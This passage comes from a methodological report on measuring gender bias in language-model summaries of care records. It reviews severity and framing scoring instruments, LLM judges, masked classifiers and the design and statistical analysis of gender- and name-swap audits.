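Some accounts of the study go further. LSE's press release opens by saying that language models "used by over half of England's local authorities" may be introducing gender bias, although it is unclear which models councils use. Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* reports as a finding that the systems in use at more than half of councils systematically underplay women's health concerns and amplify men's. Rickman tested four models in a secure research environment, not any council's system. The study also can't show that a model amplified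 men's needs, because it compared the men's summaries mainly with the women's and not with the original care records.

The paper *Sex and gender in digital mental health* wrongly says that Gemma kept objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk for the man but softened the same facts into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety" for the woman. None of Rickman's published examples from Gemma shows this, and Gemma used more mental health terms for men. The closest result comes from BART, which used "emotional" 33 times for women and six times for men, but used "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men.

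## How can severity and framing be scored?

Rickman's measures showed that Gemma wrote differently about men and women, but none directly measured how serious a person's needs seem to a reader of the summary. Evaluators can use several instruments that measure this more directly or support such a measurement.

| Instrument | Takes in | Gives | Catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or regard classifier | Sentences of the summary | A score, usually 0 to 1 | Changes in tone | Negative tone can mean hostility or a full account of need |
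| Framing label | The summary, sometimes with its source | Share of summaries that change label or count as framed | Large changes in tone or emphasis | No sense of degree |
| Direct severity rating | The summary alone, with gender masked | Scores for need, urgency and independence | Understatement from any cause | Raters disagree |
| Quality rubric | The summary and its source | A score for each quality | Errors, omissions, blaming language | Too coarse for small differences |
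| Masked classifier | Many summaries | Accuracy at guessing gender | Any consistent difference | No direction |
| Outcome prediction | Many summaries and what happened later | Accuracy of the prediction | Loss of facts that predict the outcome | Ignores other needs |

### Two checks on any scorer

A scorer must give equal scores to swapped versions of the same source. Otherwise its own bias becomes part of the measured gap between groups, which is why Rickman dropped one sentiment model. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* describes a similar problem with a classifier trained on film reviews. The classifier rated texts about 5 percentage points less likely to be positive with female pronouns than with male ones, and about 10 points less likely with gender-neutral pronouns. Replacing "she" with "they" is therefore safe only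 if the evaluator also replaces "he" with "they" in the men's texts.

Scores will rarely be exactly equal, so the evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, such as a tenth of the smallest gap that would matter. A non-significant difference on 20 pairs is weak evidence that the true difference is that small. The evaluator should also swap the gender in some finished summaries and score them again, because a scorer that gives equal scores to long source texts might not do so with short summaries.

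A scorer that gave every text a 5 would pass this check, so the evaluator also needs to test whether the scorer is sensitive to changes in severity. The evaluator can take summaries that state needs plainly, soften or delete some of those needs by hand, and see whether the edited summaries get lower severity scores than the originals. Summaries A and B of Mrs Ellis's care note would make one such pair.

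### Sentiment and regard

Sentiment classifiers are fast and need little compute, but most were trained on text unlike care records. SiEBERT, for example, was trained on 15 datasets of reviews and social media posts, where negative language often expresses displeasure. In a care note, "she is unable to wash or dress without help" sounds negative because it describes a serious need, and a summary that omits it will sound more positive.

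This is probably why Gemma's summaries of men were more negative and mentioned more health problems. The negative tone reflected the greater need they described. But "she refuses help and is difficult" also sounds negative, and the experiments on stigmatising notes suggest that such wording leads readers to offer less care. A single tone score can't distinguish descriptions of need from stigmatising wording. Regard has the same weakness if it scores a description of illness as a negative portrayal of the person.

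To interpret the sign, an evaluator has to check which facts each summary keeps. If the more negative summary also keeps more facts about need, its tone probably reflects those facts. If both keep the same facts, the difference is in the wording, and someone has to read the sentences to see whether they describe a need or criticise the person.

### Framing labels

Another approach is to give the source and the summary a label each and count how often the two differ. Alessa and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label texts as positive, neutral or negative, and calculated

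framing-change fraction = summaries whose label differs from the source's ÷ all summaries

Four models were tested on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. On average, the label changed in 21.86% of cases. The last two columns below are sums of the published figures for each kind of change.

| Model | Source texts | Label changed | More positive | More negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
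| GPT-3.5-turbo | Reviews | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reviews | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Reviews | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Reviews | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | News | 24.8% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | News | 22.1% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | News | 21.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | News | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

The fraction of labels that change doesn't show the direction of the change. GPT-3.5-turbo changed the label of 16% of reviews, and about as many became more positive as more negative. In a swap audit, a model could change the same fraction of labels for both genders while making women's summaries more positive and men's more negative. Evaluators should therefore report the two directions separately.

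Labelling errors also inflate the fraction. When Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 Amazon reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it independently mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary had changed the framing. The fraction for three of the four models on reviews is roughly that size.

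The real effect of errors is probably smaller, because a source that is hard to label often has a summary that is hard to label in the same way, and because star ratings don't always match what people write. Still, in one published example, GPT-4o-mini labelled a review neutral and its summary negative, though a reader could fairly call both negative. The customer praises a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and returns it, and the summary also mentions the return. Labelling each source and a harmless paraphrase of it would show how many of the label changes are errors.

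Three labels are also too few for care records. A summary that softens half of a note about someone with Parkinson's disease and two recent falls may still be labelled negative.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, use a broader definition. They call a summary framed if it presents the article through an identifiable interpretation, whether by evaluative words, blame, emphasis or omission. In their example, a human-written summary reports a study's finding that some burgers and sausages on sale in South Africa were made from donkey, goat or water buffalo. A model's summary of the same article says the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

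Their benchmark, FIFO, contains 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 models. A jury of three OpenAI models voted on whether each was framed. An expert in linguistics also labelled 320 of them, consulting a second expert when unsure. The jury and the expert labels agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.616. The experts called 77.8% of the jury's "framed" summaries framed, along with 16.3% of those the jury had called "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi use these figures to correct the jury's results:

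framing rate = 0.778 × share the jury called framed + 0.163 × share the jury called not framed

Several large models had higher rates than human writers. Even on health and science, where human-written summaries had their lowest rate (31%), many of the larger models exceeded that rate.

The correction puts every rate between 16.3% and 77.8% and shrinks any difference between two models to 0.615 times its original size. It probably shrinks differences too much, because a "framed" vote is more likely to be correct for a model that frames often than for one that rarely does. Evaluators who use this method to compare women's and men's summaries should get expert labels for both groups and check each group's error rates separately.

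FIFO's labels also describe the summary, not how it differs from the article. A summary could count as framed whether it exaggerates a need, understates it, or repeats the article's own slant. Framed texts were longer on average (147 words versus 83), so differences in length between groups could contribute to differences in framing rates.

### Rating severity directly

The simplest way to find out how serious a need looks is to ask people who have read only the summary. No standard scale for this appears to exist for care summaries, but a blind protocol could work like this:

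1. Replace names, titles and pronouns with the same neutral words in both versions, and do the same with other clues such as "widow" or "husband".
2. Shuffle the summaries so that no rater sees two versions of the same record. Don't tell raters which model wrote a summary or that the study is about gender.
3. Ask for three scores from 0 to 10: how much help the person needs, how soon someone should assess them, and how well they could manage alone. Describe several points on each scale, such as "cannot wash, dress or eat without another person" for a need of 8.
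4. Let raters answer "cannot tell", and count those answers separately.
5. Have other raters score a sample of the original records on the same scales, so that the severity shift can be calculated as well as the group gap.
6. Include some summaries twice to see how consistent each rater is.

The three scores can change separately. Someone with advanced dementia in a good nursing home has great needs but may not need an urgent assessment. In summary B, "despite recent falls, she continues to live in her flat" might raise Mrs Ellis's score for independence without changing her score for need. A higher independence score makes the situation look less serious, so anyone combining the scores has to reverse its sign first.

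Raters need a "cannot tell" option because vague summaries would otherwise force them to guess. If raters choose 5 whenever they are unsure, vagueness will make serious needs look milder and mild needs look more serious. These two effects could cancel out when scores are averaged over a mixed set of records.

Raters can also compare two masked summaries of the same record and choose the one in which the person seems to need help sooner, or answer "no difference". This should pick up smaller differences, because it doesn't matter if one rater scores more harshly than another. But it doesn't measure how far either summary shifts from the source, and it draws attention to differences that a care manager, who sees only one summary, might never notice.

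Masking the person's gender stops raters' stereotypes from affecting the scores. Care managers do see the person's gender, however, so an evaluator interested in their decisions would also need some unmasked ratings.

### Existing rubrics

Health researchers have tested rubrics that partly cover severity and framing. Doctors using the PDSQI-9, from *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, read a patient's notes and score a summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities: citations, accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organisation, clarity, brevity and synthesis. For a ninth item, they mark yes or no for whether the notes contain stigmatising language, and do the same for the summary.

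Seven doctors completed 779 evaluations, which typically took about ten minutes each. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently raters score the same summaries, was 0.867 for the average score of a panel. With five raters, the standard conversion gives a reliability of about 0.57 for a single rater, close to the study's other agreement figure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575). An evaluator who uses only one rater per summary should expect the lower reliability.

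Thoroughness is the most relevant quality for detecting understated needs, but its scale doesn't distinguish between two important omissions and many. A summary with one important omission scores 3, and a summary with more than one scores 1. Summary B leaves out the weight loss, the broken wrist and the arthritis, so it would probably get a 1, the same score as a summary that gave only Mrs Ellis's age. Doctors also disagreed more about thoroughness when the notes were longer, which is a concern for care records that cover decades.

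Raters answered yes or no to whether each text contained stigmatising language, which includes blame, labels such as "addict", and doubting words such as "claims". They all gave the same answer for 87% of summaries, but for only 61% of the original notes. The question is useful for detecting hostile wording, but a yes-or-no answer can't show that one summary is slightly worse than another.

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, developed rubrics specifically for bias. They used them on a medical chatbot's answers to questions, not on summaries. Raters looked for six problems:

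- inaccuracy for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- ignoring social causes of inequality
- accepting a biased premise
- the potential to withhold opportunities, resources or information from some groups

The last is the closest to understated need.

One rubric covers a single answer, another compares two answers to the same question, and a third compares answers to two questions that differ only in details such as race or gender. The third would suit a swap audit. It also includes a question about whether the ideal answers should differ, which would help an evaluator find records where changing the gender changes what a good summary should include.

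The study collected 17,099 ratings, and the results depended on who was rating. On one mixed set of questions, doctors found bias in 7.8% of answers and health equity experts in 22.0%. Members of the public reported more bias than either group. Agreement between raters was modest on one statistic and poor on another.

Raters also missed known problems. One answer repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, and only one of five doctors and one of five equity experts flagged it. If experts can overlook a plain falsehood, they will probably miss a lot when asked whether a mild summary is "biased". Pfohl and colleagues suggest that raters may have missed problems because of tiredness or the number of concepts they had to consider. Raters have a simpler task in the severity protocol, because they only judge how much help someone seems to need.

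### Can a language model do the rating?

Human ratings are expensive, so many evaluators use LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In those that compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. Judges may favour the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. Evaluators can reduce these biases by randomising the order of answers, hiding which model wrote the text, controlling its length, repeating the judgement and combining several judges.

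Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had language models fill in the PDSQI-9. OpenAI's o3-mini did best. On 40 test summaries, the median score from its seven runs had an ICC of 0.818 with the median score from the seven doctors. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents.

This is encouraging, but a swap audit is a harder test. The PDSQI-9 researchers deliberately prompted some models to make mistakes, so the summaries ranged from good to very poor, which makes agreement easier to reach. In a swap audit, two summaries of the same record may differ by only a few words, and a judge that can tell a good summary from a very poor one may miss the difference. Croxford and colleagues also left the stigmatising-language item out of their item-by-item comparison of scores, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judge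 scores that item.

Letting several judges discuss a summary didn't help. The best group of o3-mini agents had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.768. In one case, two agents gave a summary's organisation a 5 and the group accepted that score, while o3-mini alone gave it a 3, the same as the doctors' median. Independent scores are also more useful in an audit because they show how much the judges disagree.

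That disagreement can change the result. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated mental health questions from simulated patients who varied in gender, race and writing style. Three models answered the questions, and three models judged whether each answer recommended self-management, a visit, or a test or referral. The judges also counted hallucinations and omissions.

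The judges' average kappa on the recommendations was 0.118, barely better than chance. Two of them agreed about self-management on only 25% of answers. Agreement on tests and referrals was 96% to 98%, but only because the judges answered "no" almost every time, and the kappas for that question ranged from 0 to 0.375.

Whether groups differed significantly depended on which model wrote the answers and which model judged them. In the clearest contradiction, two judges were given the same set of answers. One judge's scores showed that people who wrote with few details were more likely to be told to seek care than people who wrote with many, and the other's showed the opposite. Both results were statistically significant. The recommendations did not differ significantly by gender or race.

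The judges had only 7 to 13 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 would probably agree more often, but an evaluator can't assume that they agree about small differences in severity. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. In a swap audit, it would also help to report each judge's gap separately. If the gap is −1 for one judge and 0 for the other two, the average of −0.33 hides their disagreement.

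### Guessing the person's gender

Unlike the instruments described so far, which look for something specific, a masked classifier can find differences that nobody thought to look for. The evaluator removes names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the summaries, then trains a program to guess whether each one came from the woman's or the man's version of the record. Every record appears in both versions, so random guessing would be right half the time. If the program does reliably better than that on new records, the summaries differ in some consistent way.

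All the summaries of one record must go into the same set, either training or test. Suppose a model summarised Mr Ellis's record six times and mentioned his piano each time. If some of those summaries were in the training set, the program could recognise the others by the piano, which would not be evidence of how the model writes about men in general.

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes from two American hospitals, then trained programs to tell Black patients' notes from white patients' notes. The best programs had an AUROC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other, where 0.5 is chance. Forty-two doctors could not reliably identify race from the same kind of redacted notes, so careful readers can miss patterns that a program detects.

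In one example, a program classified the patient described in an excerpt as Black. When the researchers added "Loving and caring, independent with cares" from another note, the program classified the patient as white.

Some of the differences in those notes were legitimate, since conditions such as sickle cell disease are more common among Black patients. More worryingly, words for bruising and redness predicted that a patient was white, although nurses should record these signs for everyone. A swap audit is easier to interpret because both versions of a record describe the same needs, so any remaining difference comes from the summarising model's behaviour, mistakes in the swap, or clues that the masking missed. Inspecting the most predictive words, as Adam and colleagues did, is a good way to find such clues.

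Accuracy above chance shows that the two groups' summaries differ, but not in which direction or how much the difference matters. Suppose 60% of women's summaries begin with "The text describes" and 35% of men's do. With equal numbers of each, a program that guessed "woman" whenever it saw that phrase and "man" otherwise would be right 62.5% of the time, even if the summaries made both groups' needs look equally serious. Accuracy at chance level doesn't prove equal treatment either, because the program may be too simple or have too few records to learn from.

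### Predicting an outcome from the summary

Another indirect test is whether a summary keeps the information needed to predict something about the patient. In *DistillNote*, Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025) generated more than 192,000 summaries of hospital admission notes. They trained three language models to predict a diagnosis of heart failure from either the full notes or one of three types of summary.

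| Text | Average length | AUROC across three models |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 words | 0.935 to 0.941 |
| Summary written in one step | 262 words | 0.926 to 0.929 |
| Four short summaries on separate topics | 195 words | 0.916 to 0.926 |
| Those four condensed into one | 87 words | 0.873 to 0.917 |

The summaries kept most of the relevant information. The shortest ones did worst on this test even though an LLM judge scored them highest for factual accuracy, so the test measures something that the judge's scores don't.

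The main results weren't broken down by patient group, but the method could be adapted for a swap audit. An evaluator could train a model on original care records to predict, for example, whether someone would move into a care home within a year. The evaluator would then apply the model to the masked summaries and compare the predicted risk for each pair. A lower average predicted risk for women would suggest that their summaries had omitted or softened more of the relevant facts.

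Comparing AUROC alone wouldn't be enough, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks people. If every summary understated the person's risk by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. Boll and colleagues also trained a separate model on each type of summary, so each model could have learned what vague phrases usually mean. A single model trained on original records avoids this problem, but it might handle summaries less well because they differ from its training data.

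The choice of outcome matters too. Heart failure has little to do with whether someone can dress themselves. Hours of care would be more relevant, but they reflect past decisions. If women received less care than men with the same needs, a model could learn to give less weight to the needs that women more often have.

### Which instruments to combine

A coverage check, blind severity ratings and a masked classifier would work well together for most audits of care summaries. The coverage check shows which facts each group's summaries leave out or soften. The severity ratings show how much this changes a reader's impression, and in which direction. The classifier can detect consistent differences that the other two missed.

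People who make care decisions should rate a random sample of summaries. At least three LLM judges from different developers can rate the rest if they pass both checks on scorers and find roughly the same gap as the human raters on the shared sample. Otherwise, the human result should take priority, even though it will be less precise.

Sentiment scores are useful for choosing which pairs to read first. The PDSQI-9's stigmatising-language item adds a check for hostile wording, which a severity rater could mistake for evidence of need. Outcome prediction is worth the effort only for an organisation with thousands of records linked to later outcomes.

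The results won't always agree. If the classifier beats chance but coverage and severity are the same for both groups, the summaries may differ only in habits of phrasing, such as opening with "The text describes". If women's summaries keep fewer facts but get the same severity ratings, the missing facts may not have mattered to the raters, or the raters may have filled the gaps with their own assumptions. The number of "cannot tell" answers would help distinguish between these two explanations.

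## How should a gender or name swap audit be designed and analysed?

A swap audit can give misleading results if the two versions of a record differ in more than gender, for example because one reads less naturally than the other. Variation between runs can also be mistaken for bias. Most of the design and analysis deals with these two problems.

### Counterfactual fairness

The idea behind swap audits comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if every possible result would have been just as likely had the person belonged to a different group:

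P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute (here, gender), and X is everything else known about the person. A←a′ means changing the attribute to a′. Both sides describe the same person, but the right-hand side changes her gender and anything that depends on it.

Working out what depends on gender requires a causal model, a set of equations for what affects what. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, people of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to crash. An insurer that charges more for red cars treats these people unfairly, even if it never uses race to set prices.

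A swap audit changes only the words that indicate gender, so it needs no causal model. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the audit tests whether a model responds to those words, which isn't the same as testing a causal counterfactual.

The definition also needs adapting for free text. An evaluator can estimate how likely a model is to choose each of five urgency levels, but a summary has so many possible wordings that any one of them is very unlikely. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) gets round this with a scoring function. A program scores many texts generated from each version, and the evaluator compares the two sets of scores. For severity, fairness then means that

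sev(summary of the female version) and sev(summary of the male version) have the same distribution

This is stricter than a group gap of zero. Suppose half of a woman's summaries score 4 and half score 8, while all of the man's score 6. The averages are equal, but she has an even chance of getting a summary that seriously understates her needs. The 2019 paper uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is how far scores have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, and is 2 in this example.

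### Why ordinary texts give misleading results

Steen and Markert used news articles to show the problems with comparing summaries of unaltered texts about women and men. In two large collections, 62% and 74% of gendered words such as "he" or "mother" were male. Articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words about family.

Steen and Markert then ran four simple summarising programs whose biases they knew because they had written the rules. The scores below are for one of the collections. They measure how far the mix of male and female words in the summaries is from a reference mix, so zero means no measured bias.

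| Program | Reference: equal numbers | Reference: the articles' own mix |
|---|---|---|
| Picks three sentences at random | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Picks the first three sentences | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Picks more sentences from sport articles, ignoring gender | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Favours men in sport articles and women in family articles | 0.02 | 0.10 |

When the reference was equal numbers of men and women, the only deliberately sexist program got the best score. Using the articles' own gender mix as the reference corrected the first two scores, but the program that ignored gender still scored worse than the sexist one. The same could happen with care records if, for example, a model summarised dementia vaguely and more women than men had it.

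Steen and Markert made 20 controlled versions of each of 683 news articles by changing first names, pronouns and titles. They tested seven summarising models on the resulting 13,660 texts. Some versions mixed men and women, so a summary could mention one gender and leave out the other. In other versions, everyone had the same gender.

The models were about equally likely to mention a man or a woman from the article. But when they added a person who was not in the article and whose gender the researchers could identify, that person was a man 81% to 94% of the time. Many of these men were public figures from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev.

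A program classified each summary, with names and pronouns masked, by whether the article was about men or women, and was right 52% to 62% of the time. In one model's summaries, "first woman" or "first female" appeared 23 times to describe the first person of that gender to hold a position, while "first man" appeared once and "first male" never did.

These results offer limited reassurance about care records because they come from older models, such as Llama 2, and from news articles, which usually put the most important facts first. Steen and Markert warn that bias might appear when it is harder to choose what to include. A later benchmark, *HALF* (2025), reuses the articles with one male and one female version of each. This takes less computation, but each article's result then depends on a single choice of names.

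### Making the pairs

The records should resemble the ones the tool will summarise in practice, including their length. Every word that indicates the person's gender then has to change. For Mrs Ellis, the edits could include these:

| Type of word | Edit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Mrs Ellis → Mr Ellis | "Mrs" suggests that she is or was married, but "Mr" doesn't |
| Pronoun | her → his or him | Simple find-and-replace can't tell which is right |
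| Word for the person as a relative | "visits her mother" → "visits her father" | The daughter must stay a daughter, so the first "her" doesn't change |
| Spouse | husband → wife | Changing it alters a second person's gender, but leaving it implies a same-sex marriage |
| Other nouns | widow → widower, lady → gentleman | Easy to miss |

There is no perfect answer for spouses. The evaluator could use "spouse" in both versions, or report results separately for records that mention one.

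A gender swap audit has to exclude records that are mainly about something sex-specific, such as pregnancy or prostate cancer. If the sex-specific detail is minor, such as a hysterectomy thirty years ago, auditors can delete it by hand from both versions.

The next step is to check that the swap changed nothing else. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, made this easy by putting all the demographic details in an opening header and keeping the clinical text below it identical in both versions of a case. Real care records mention gender throughout, so evaluators can instead replace every word on the swap list with a placeholder, such as [PRONOUN], in both versions. The two texts should then match exactly.

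This would detect a one-word substitution, which Rickman's word counts could miss, but not a "lady" left unchanged in both versions. Someone should therefore also search for remaining gendered words and read a sample of the pairs.

### Rules or rewriting by a model?

Auditors can make the edits with fixed rules or with a language model. Steen and Markert used rules because text written by a language model can carry its own biases. Their rules left words such as "chairman" unchanged, so they also edited 100 articles by hand to check whether this mattered, and they report no significant effect.

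For the largest Llama 2 model, however, the score for telling the men's and women's summaries apart did change. It rose from 0.10 to 0.26, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The rise may only reflect repeated words like "chairwoman", as the researchers had masked only names and pronouns.

A language model handles awkward sentences better, but it may change too much or too little. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) filters out rewrites with large unnecessary additions or deletions, then has people rate the rest.

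Rewriting can also affect one gender's texts more than the other's. In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), people read women's biographies that a program had turned into men's. They identified the subject as male in only 82% of cases and found the originals more readable. If every male version in an audit were a rewrite, the effects of poorer writing could be mistaken for a gender gap.

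Using equal numbers of records about women and men solves much of this problem. Suppose the true gap is g and editing a record changes its summary's severity score by e. The measured gap is then

- g − e for records originally about women, where the male version is the edited one
- g + e for records originally about men, where the female version is the edited one

The average of the two is g, and half their difference is e. This works only if editing has the same effect in both directions, so clean edits still matter. For care records, I would have a language model suggest edits and a program reject any that aren't on an approved list.

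### Swapping gender words, names or both

A name can suggest age, ethnicity and class as well as gender. Changing "Joan" to "Jason", for example, also makes the person sound younger, whereas changing "Mrs Ellis" to "Mr Ellis" changes only the title. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each group, which helps to separate the effect of one unusual name from the effect of the group.

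*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of gender and name swaps. It audited triage decisions, but the design also applies to summaries. Five models rated the urgency of emergency patients from short descriptions, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, in 374,275 evaluations. The clinical details came from a Boston hospital's records, and the researchers added invented first names that matched each patient's gender and race.

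The main swap changed both gender and name in 9,346 pairs. For two of the models, Young and Matthews also tested each change separately. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the urgency rating changed. The F/M ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman received the less urgent rating divided by the number in which the man did.

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1, flip rate | DeepSeek-V3.1, F/M | Gemini-3-Flash, flip rate | Gemini-3-Flash, F/M |
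|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

Changing gender words alone made women seem less urgent in DeepSeek's case, and adding a matching name strengthened the effect. Young and Matthews conclude that Gemini's bias against women appears only when gender and name change together.

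In the Gemini tests, the separate swaps ran on a different cloud service from the original ratings they were compared with, which could explain why changing one detail flipped more ratings than changing two. The DeepSeek tests all used the same service. Evaluators should run every version through the same service, in random order and over the same period.

The results also varied with the patients' age. With the combined swap, Gemini's F/M ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. An audit of mostly younger people's records could miss a bias that matters in older people's care.

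### Measuring the noise floor

Before testing any models, Young and Matthews decided to attribute a flip rate below 5% to random variation. All five models exceeded this threshold. They also sent the same 500 descriptions to Gemini twice, and two of the 499 valid pairs of ratings differed, a noise floor of 0.4%.

The other models may be much noisier. In another part of the study, the researchers removed the name, gender and age from every description, which should have made the two versions of each patient's description identical. Any flips would then be noise.

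| Model | Flip rate after the swap | Flip rate with details removed | F/M after the swap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) |

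Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are more sensitive to gender than random variation can explain. The flip rates don't support that for the last three models in the table, whose ratings changed about as often, or more often, when the two texts should have been the same. This comparison isn't a perfect measure of noise, because removing a patient's age may make the decision harder and the ratings less stable.

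But DeepSeek's F/M ratio still shows a bias. About 8.2% of pairs flipped against the woman and 3.8% against the man, whereas random noise should affect both equally.

Bellibatlu and colleagues explain how a flip rate can hide such a bias. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and its probability of saying yes is p(f) for the woman and p(m) for the man. Then

expected flip rate = average noise floor + (p(f) − p(m))²

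If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the noise floors are 48% and 50%, which average 49%. The expected flip rate is 50%. A difference of ten percentage points in the probabilities therefore raises the flip rate by only one percentage point, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence of fairness.

The same problem affects severity scores if an evaluator ignores the direction of each difference. The average size of the difference between Mrs Ellis's and Mr Ellis's summaries will be mostly noise. If the evaluator keeps the plus and minus signs, the noise tends to cancel and a consistent gap remains. Biases in opposite directions on different records also cancel, so checking the results for each type of record also helps.

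Bellibatlu and colleagues ran six models up to ten times on the same 16 cases and found noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7%. Neither the models' size nor their developer predicted the floor. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word, removed the noise in three of four models run locally. At the same setting, a model on a cloud service still gave inconsistent results in 2.3% of comparisons. An audit should therefore measure noise with the settings the care service uses.

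Some researchers drop unstable models from their audits. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) excluded one that gave consistent predictions only 3.7% of the time. That makes sense when comparing models for research, but a council that already uses such a model needs to know how unstable it is.

### Comparing the swap with a harmless edit

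Rerunning a model on the same text doesn't show how it responds to small edits in general. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed for 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed for 14.1%.

They also reanalysed part of the MedPerturb study, comparing each edit with paraphrases that changed about as many words. None of the gender effects was significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing. In a separate check on changes to gender and writing style, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the effect of paraphrasing.

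For care records, changing "Mrs Ellis" to "Mrs Harris" is a useful control. It changes about as much text as a gender swap and is less likely than a paraphrase to alter the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a clinical paraphrase can shift the emphasis, which would make a real gender effect harder to detect.

The paraphrase control matters most for measures that don't account for the direction of a change. Yang and colleagues also asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But a regression that accounted for direction showed a clear shift away from "professor" when a man's biography was changed to a woman's.

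### Analysing the pairs

Summaries of the same record are not independent, so the evaluator should average the scores from repeated runs of each version and analyse one difference per record. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing paired differences and using clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between related results.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

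In their eating disorder study, for example, McCalla and colleagues collected 5,760 model diagnoses for ambiguous cases and estimated that female patients had 0.43 times the odds of an anorexia diagnosis that male patients had (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.49). The ambiguous cases came from just three versions of the clinical description, so the narrow interval is little evidence of how the models would diagnose patients with other histories.

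A permutation test is a simple way to get a p-value. If gender has no effect, the labels "female" and "male" within each pair are interchangeable. A program randomly reverses the sign of some records' differences, recalculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. With only five records, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

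A mixed model is more flexible. In simplified form, it is

score = record + average gender gap + this record's own departure from that gap + run-to-run error

The statistical model can also include terms for summary length, language model and rater. The term for each record's departure from the average gender gap is important because, without it, the analysis would count ten runs of one record as ten separate pieces of evidence about the gap.

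### How many records and runs?

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 points on a 0 to 10 severity scale. Assume that the true gap varies between records with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0. With k runs of each version, the variance of one record's difference is

0.3² + 2 × 1.0²/k = 0.09 + 2/k

The 2 is there because both versions have run-to-run noise. The standard sample size formula is

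records = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ gap²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power.

| Runs per version | Variance | Records needed | Total summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 1,639 | 3,278 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 855 | 3,420 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 385 | 3,850 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 228 | 4,560 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 149 | 5,960 |

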